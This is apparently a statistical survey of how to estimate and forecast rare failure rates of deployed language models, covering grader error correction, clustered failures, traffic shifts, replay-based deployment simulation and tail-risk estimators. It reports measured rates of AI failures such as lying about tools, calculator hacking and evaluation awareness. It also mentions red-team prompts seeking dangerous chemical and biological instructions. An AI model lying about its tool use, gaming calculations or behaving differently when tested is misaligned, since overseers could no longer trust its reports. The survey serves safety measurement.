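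Failure counts in a later week will vary more than the sample suggests, because users will meet the full stream. At 12 failures per million turns, the next week's 10 million turns have an expected 120 failures. The Poisson model gives a standard deviation of 11, but with a variance-to-mean ratio of 4.2 it is 22. Even if the rate is exactly 12 per million, the chance of 150 or more failures that week is about 10%, compared with 0.5% under the Poisson model. An operator who planned review staff from the sample's apparent Poisson behaviour would be short of reviewers far more often than expected.

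Williams and colleagues' error bars show one standard error, calculated as if the sampled items were independent. These error bars suit the average rates in the sampled traffic, but they don't cover the week-to-week changes that the researchers also found.

The simple interval also depends on the sample being spread evenly over the period, since a single short stretch can contain a whole burst of failures or miss it.

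### False alarms and missed failures

A grader makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of failing turns that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good turns that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is θ, the sensitivity r and the false-alarm rate f, the expected share of flagged turns is:

flag rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

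θ = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, whose paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models used as graders.

Suppose the grader flags 22 turns per million in the invented log, with 10 false alarms per million and 80% sensitivity. The corrected rate is (22 − 10)/0.8, or about 15 per million. The twelve failures counted so far would then be the ones the grader caught, and it would have missed about three more.

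When failures are rare, false alarms can distort the estimate much more than missed failures do. Dobi and colleagues show that if 0.1% of items are violations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good items, about half of its flags are false. Missing 10% of the violations would lower the estimate by only 10%. They normally report the uncorrected figure, and apply the correction when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the flag rate. In the example here, the false-alarm rate is 45% of the flag rate, so the correction applies.

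The sensitivity must refer to the same unit as the flags. A grader that independently catches 80% of failing turns would catch at least one failing turn in about 94% of the log's failing conversations, because A, B and C each contain several failing turns. Using 94% to correct a count of turns would make the estimated rate too low.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges in a live system of transaction agents, found that the judge recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns. At that sensitivity, a reported failure rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. The study gives that range only as an illustration, because the sensitivity was measured per pattern and the flags were counted per turn. It also notes that the correction can't be used if the judge raises no flags. In that case, an operator who knows the sensitivity can still set an upper limit on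 the failure rate. With no flags in 300,000 independent turns, the rule-of-three limit is 12.5 failures per million turns at 80% sensitivity and 50 per million at 20%.

### How uncertainty about false alarms can swamp the rate

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the grader's error rates. If the grader in the example cleared 99.998% of good turns instead of 99.999%, its false-alarm rate would be 20 per million instead of 10, and the estimated failure rate would fall from 15 to 2.5 per million.

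Few validation sets can be used to distinguish real flags from false ones when flags are this rare. An operator who checks 10,000 good turns and finds no false alarms can only limit the false-alarm rate to 300 per million. That limit is nearly 14 times the rate of all flags, so the 22 flags could all be false or all be real.

A survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020 had the same problem. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimates the prevalence at 1.89%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data are compatible even with 0% prevalence if the false-positive rate was high enough, though common sense rules that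 out for a county of about two million people. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) attributes the uncertainty to the number of known negatives, which was too small to reliably separate true positives from false ones.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate when the operator estimates all three inputs independently:

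variance of θ ≈ (variance of flag rate + θ² × variance of r + (1 − θ)² × variance of f) / (r − f)²

Suppose the operator counted the 10 false alarms in a separate million good turns and estimated the 80% sensitivity from 50 known failures. If turns are independent, the three parts of the variance formula are, in order, 34, 1 and 16 (failures per million)². The 95% interval around 15 per million is then about 1 to 29. With the clustered variance for the twelve true flags, it widens to about −6 to 36, so the data no longer rule out a rate near zero.

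With only 22 flags, the operator can do better by reading them all. If careful reviewers confirm 12, the operator no longer needs the false-alarm rate, and the estimate is 12/0.8, again 15 per million. The interval for independent turns narrows to about 6 to 24. The operator still needs a separate estimate of the grader's sensitivity, which can't be determined from flagged turns alone.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula makes every error larger. A sensitivity of 80% multiplies an error in the flag rate by 1.25, and a sensitivity of 20% multiplies it by 5.

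The uncertainty can also hide a difference between two groups. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two arms of an experiment separately and included the uncertainty about the grader in the result. The difference between the arms could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. The calculation allowed for missed failures even when the validation data had none, since a grader that catches every failure in a small test may still miss some in the log.

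### Grader errors that cluster by topic

The correction assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same everywhere, but grader errors often depend on the subject of the conversation. Williams and colleagues used one detector to judge whether a conversation was a test of the model. Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, and the school-related ones would rise and fall with the school year.

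In the earlier example, a court ruling is the subject of ten conversations in a normal week and 300 when it makes headlines. Suppose every false alarm comes from these conversations, because the grader mistakes a real but obscure case for an invented one in 1% of their turns. A normal week then has one false alarm on average, which matches the rate of 10 per million, and the headline week has about 30. If the operator subtracts the usual one and divides by 0.8, the corrected estimate for the headline week is 36 failing turns, even if there were none.

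If the grader misses failures independently, the ones it catches look less clustered than the failures really are. Independent false alarms have a similar effect, according to a second formula from Teich and Saleh. With a true ratio of 4.2, 80% sensitivity and ten independent false alarms for every twelve true flags, the flags would have a ratio of about 2.4. But missed failures can also cluster. A grader that doesn't understand a topic may miss every failure in a conversation, so the whole cluster would be absent from the flags.

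Resampling can include some of this uncertainty in the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The study computed intervals for the corrected rates by repeatedly resampling whole papers and drawing new values for the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. An operator could resample whole conversations in the same way. The method still assumes that the error rates hold for every kind of item, and the paper describes this as untested for pairs of human-written comments.

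A better validation sample helps more. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs with the same selection probabilities as the main sample and apply the same weights, so the estimated error rates reflect the content users saw. An operator can also estimate the false-alarm rate for each large topic and weight it by the topic's traffic that week, although estimating a separate rate for every topic would require checking many more turns.

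When measured violations suddenly increase, Pinterest has the same items labelled again. Experts then review the flagged items that most influence the estimate before the team accepts the increase as real. The equivalent check for the week of the court ruling would require reading about 30 flagged turns.

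## Carrying a rate to later traffic and new model versions

Even with no sampling or grading error, a failure rate measured over the last ten weeks describes only the traffic from those weeks and the version of the system that handled it. By next week, users may be asking about other things, a heavy user may have left, or the operator may have edited the system prompt or replaced the model.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts a language-model service with a coin toss, where the mechanism behind each trial is known. The service has a changing mix of users, purposes, languages, conversation histories, retrieved documents and serving conditions. A failure rate is an average over that mix, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

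### Changes in traffic and changes in risk

If topic j makes up a share wⱼ of conversations, and a share rⱼ of the conversations on that topic fail, then:

overall failure rate = sum of wⱼ × rⱼ over all topics

News and new users mostly change the shares wⱼ. A new model or system prompt mostly changes the risks rⱼ. Both can happen in the same week, as in this extension of the court-ruling example, where every failure comes from conversations about the ruling:

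| | Old model, normal week | Old model, headline week | New model, headline week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about the ruling, out of 10,000 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that each one fails | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected failing conversations | 0.1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The new model is half as likely as the old one to fail in any given conversation about the ruling. But an operator who launched it in the headline week and compared that week with a normal one would find that failures had become 15 times as common. A fair comparison applies the old model's risks to the headline week's traffic, which gives 3 expected failures, compared with 1.5 for the new model.

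This reweighting requires estimating the risk for each topic, but there is little data on a rare failure. Three failures in 300 conversations are consistent with any risk from 0.2% to 2.9%. There is no data on topics that no one has raised before.

### Sampling error, weekly variation and lasting change

A forecast from past weeks can be wrong because the log contains few failures, because next week happens to be unusual, or because the long-run rate has changed. More data helps with the first problem but does little for the other two.

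Let θ be the long-run rate per turn, N the number of turns in a week, and D the design effect. Suppose each week has its own underlying rate, and these weekly rates vary around θ with standard deviation τ. If the weeks are independent, the difference between next week's observed rate and the average of the last m weeks has variance:

(Dθ/N + τ²) × (1 + 1/m)

The first term in the bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as traffic grows. The second is the variation between weeks, which remains however many turns each week contains. A lasting change adds a fixed error that averaging more old weeks won't remove.

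Take again the service with a hundred times the traffic of the invented log, which expects 120 failures a week and has a design effect of 4.2. Assume that its weekly rates vary with a standard deviation of 50% of the mean. After ten weeks at an average of 120, the operator launches a new model and sees 200 failures in the first week. Whether a rise of 80 looks alarming depends on what the calculation includes:

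| What the calculation allows for | Standard deviation of the difference | Rise of 80, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent turns | 11 | 7.0 |
| Clustering within conversations | 23 | 3.4 |
| Clustering and weekly variation | 67 | 1.2 |

With weekly variation included, one such week is no reason to attribute the rise to the new model. If the count averaged 200 for four weeks, the rise would be 2.1 standard deviations, fairly strong evidence of a change. Ten times as much traffic would hardly have helped, because the standard deviation of a weekly count would only fall from 53% to 50% of the mean.

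The four-week calculation assumes that one week's rate doesn't predict the next. If rates drift slowly, as they did on the Los Alamos computers, four high weeks may all be part of one long swing. The operator can avoid this problem by running both versions at once and assigning users to them at random. The same news then affects traffic to both versions, so a lasting difference between them must come from the models or from chance.

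The value of τ is hard to measure. Even with many failures each week, ten weeks of data only narrow a standard deviation to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. In the invented log, the operator can't tell whether τ is above zero, because the failures in week 4 could reflect either a cluster or a high rate that week.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Random assignment requires a model already in use. Before a release, an operator can instead keep the conversations fixed and change the model, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation. The operator cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then label the new replies, and the share that fail is the forecast failure rate.

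Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of failure by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set.

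In 13 cases, the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, was right in 7.

This is encouraging, but the 92% comes from only thirteen cases, so its exact 95% interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases are independent. Only four of them come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the other nine come from retrospective tests on earlier releases. The cases were also selected because their rates changed by a factor of 1.5, which nobody can know before a release. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

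Forecasting the rate itself is harder. A simple rival is to assume that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation scored better than this in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the study found no support for its main hypothesis that the simulation would win overall. Some of the rates per 100,000 turns show why:

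| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, an increase that a forecast based on the previous rate would have missed. But it also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, which instead tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error.

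The average score depends heavily on a few common failures. If the fabricated-facts category were excluded, the simulation would have come out ahead. It had earlier appeared ahead with that category included, because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for it as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error reversed the result, though the earlier lead had not been statistically significant either.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed more. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Part of this contrast is automatic, because the previous rate must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

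### Where the simulation went wrong

A forecast of GPT-5.4's failure rate from GPT-5.2's conversations can be wrong because users wrote different things to GPT-5.4, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of the real service. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate beyond chance must have come from the simulated conditions.

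Those conditions accounted for most of the largest errors. If they had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from the live service. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are a more basic difficulty, because a web search or a file may give a different result when the conversation is replayed.

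For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools. A judge model then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model was given the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to outside services, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

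Changes in the conversations had a small effect over a gap of weeks between two similar models, but a larger effect in a test with older traffic. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's, so the conversations' age alone may not explain the larger error.

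Replaying a single reply can also miss contagion, because the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. In the earlier two-turn example of contagion, the real rate is 500 failures per million turns, but a simulation of the new model would show only 375 if the old model never failed. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, so missing contagion may matter little for their categories.

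OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. For a forecast of 12 failures per million turns, the real rate has an even chance of lying between 8 and 18. If errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of real rates would lie between about 3.7 and 39. But under that assumption, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would occur less than once in a million forecasts, and it occurred in a set of 60. An operator can therefore expect occasional misses far outside the 95% range.

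### How much rates move while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the three earlier models, leaving out weeks with unusually few samples. They found that the median category's rate varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, where the changes were largest, rates varied more between models than within a deployment.

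System-prompt updates and other adjustments during each deployment may explain part of this, so it doesn't show that a new model matters less than the passing of a few weeks.

Sampling error probably also adds to the variation within deployments. The study lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 over seven and a half weeks, or about 27,000 a week. In a sample that size, a failure with a constant rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear 1.3 times a week on average, and about one week in four would have none. Ratios between weeks would be large even if the underlying rate had not changed.

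The study's error bars, which treat turns as independent, don't establish how much of the variation is real. Under that assumption, a rate of 10 per 100,000 estimated from 200,000 turns has a standard error of 22%, which is less than half the median forecast error.

Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period to make their forecasts less sensitive to seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. Recent weeks resemble next week more closely, but they contain fewer failures than the full period. When rates drift quickly, an operator should give old weeks less weight, even though this widens the interval.

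### A failure probability for each prompt

A test of 1,000 prompts, with one reply to each, will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same prompts by asking how likely each one is to cause a failure, even if its first reply was fine. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment:

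1. Draw a set of test prompts, for example 1,000.
2. Generate many replies to each prompt. The share that fail estimates the prompt's failure probability, p. If the failure is one exact piece of text, the model's own word probabilities give p directly.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
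5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The line has the form ln(share) = b − cψ. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = (ln n + b)/c, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ)). A straight line is a reasonable guess because, for many distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. That distribution's upper tail shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is a straight line.

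Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 prompts fails 1% of the time and the tenth riskiest 0.1% of the time. A line through these two points, which is simpler than a fit to all ten, gives these forecasts for the riskiest prompt in a larger deployment:

| Prompts in the deployment | Failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the riskiest test prompt failed 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 13% to 4.4%. A fit to ten points is less sensitive, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same weakness.

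The riskiest prompt is only part of the danger, because many prompts with small probabilities can add up. If each prompt gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues calculate this by drawing probabilities from the test results and, for prompts riskier than any in the test, from the fitted line.

Their main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for larger sets. For the riskiest prompt, these sets held 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

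| Forecast | Line through the ten riskiest | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line is clearly the better method, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time, and an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

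Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 powers of ten. The team ran this test only on substances where no prompt in a sample of 100 had produced the information at least half the time. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt in the larger set would pass 50%.

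### What a topic surge does to the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. Their experiments satisfy this assumption because both sets come from the same pool of generated prompts. They don't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that even a trial with real users can't account for changes over time.

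Suppose each conversation is one prompt, and prompts about the court ruling fail 1% of the time while all others never fail. In a normal week with ten prompts about the ruling, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^10, or 10%. In the headline week, with 300, it is 95%. An operator who knew every prompt's failure probability exactly but assumed normal traffic would still forecast 10% for the headline week. The test might also miss the topic, because 37% of random samples of 1,000 prompts from normal traffic contain nothing about the ruling.

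The forecast for the riskiest prompt would still hold after this surge, since the highest failure probability is 1% in both weeks. In practice, that probability would probably rise too, because 300 people word their questions in more ways than ten do.

Adding the headline week to the test data doesn't fully repair the forecast. Suppose one week in ten is a headline week. The average week then has 39 prompts about the ruling, and the operator could treat every week as a random draw from this average traffic:

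| Failures in a week | Independent draws from average traffic | Nine normal weeks and one headline week |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 32% | 18% |
| Three or more | 0.7% | 5.8% |

Both columns have the same average number of failures. Assuming independence overstates the number of weeks with at least one failure and understates the number with many, as it did for the invented log. To get the second column, the operator has to forecast how often surges happen, which can't be calculated from per-prompt probabilities.

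### What the newer estimators hold fixed

Several methods published in 2026 estimate very small failure probabilities more efficiently. Some estimate the probability of failure on a single fixed prompt, while others estimate it over a fixed distribution of prompts. All of them work on one model at a time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful replies when the prompt and model are fixed and only the reply varies. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, much as weighting a sample of a log corrects for unequal selection probabilities. Its estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

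Their results also show that the failure rate on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate on another. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the system. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Their brute-force checks used only 10,000 replies per prompt, too few to confirm the lower figure, but rewording also changed many other estimates by several powers of ten.

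Angell and colleagues then forecast the riskiest of a set of unseen prompts. They split the reworded requests at random, using 30% for the estimate and 70% as the imagined deployment. The forecasts were accurate, but versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Like the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this tests forecasts for a larger number of similar prompts and provides little evidence about prompts on a different subject.

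Two other studies fix both the prompt and the model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut off a reply partway and regenerate the rest, steering towards unusual results and correcting for that bias afterwards. They demonstrate the method on a small model trained on children's stories, using it to estimate how often the model writes something very hard to read.

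Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, test whether methods that produce rare behaviour with little compute also produce it in its natural forms. For comparison, they collected real examples by generating a billion replies from one small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. No method they tried both used little compute and reproduced the natural forms faithfully. An operator who uses a low-compute method to collect examples of a failure may therefore see an unrepresentative selection.

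Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead use a fixed distribution of prompts. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%. The researchers fill templates of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers, with every combination equally likely, and learn which values cause errors. In one template, 82% of a model's failures came from problems with the fraction 2/7. They sampled such values more often and reweighted the results to correct for this. Uniform sampling would have needed up to 156 times as many runs for the same precision.

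Because these failures are concentrated, they can be found with little compute, but their rate is hard to apply to other traffic. If problems with 2/7 became twice as common, that model's failure rate on the template would rise by roughly 80%. The estimate is precise when all values are equally likely, but real users choose some numbers more often than others.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) build an artificial distribution by turning random numbers into prompts. They move in stages towards prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. The method doesn't need access to a model's internals and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. They say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how common a behaviour is in deployment.

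In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compare estimators on small models with a fixed distribution of inputs, for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One older method recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent. Their own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized far more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on how much worse an underestimate would be for the decision at hand, as well as on accuracy.

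| Method | Held fixed | Allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Earlier conversations | The model and its next reply |
| Jones and colleagues | Model and prompt distribution | Number of prompts |
| Angell and colleagues, main method | Model and prompt | Reply |
| Dorman and colleagues | Model and prompt | Reply |
| Xun and colleagues | Model and prompt | Reply |
| Kim and colleagues | Model and templates with equally likely values | Values in the prompt, and the reply |
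| Eshra and colleagues | Model and an artificial prompt distribution | Prompt |
| Parulekar and Liu | Model and input distribution | Input |

An operator can combine these approaches by replaying recent conversations on each topic through the new model and using one of the estimators that need less compute where failures are too rare to count. Multiplying each topic's risk by its expected share of next week's traffic gives a forecast. None of the methods predicts those shares, so the operator should repeat the multiplication for a normal week and for a surge in each risky topic. If a surge would make the risk unacceptable, monitoring that topic's traffic is more useful than estimating its failure probability more precisely.
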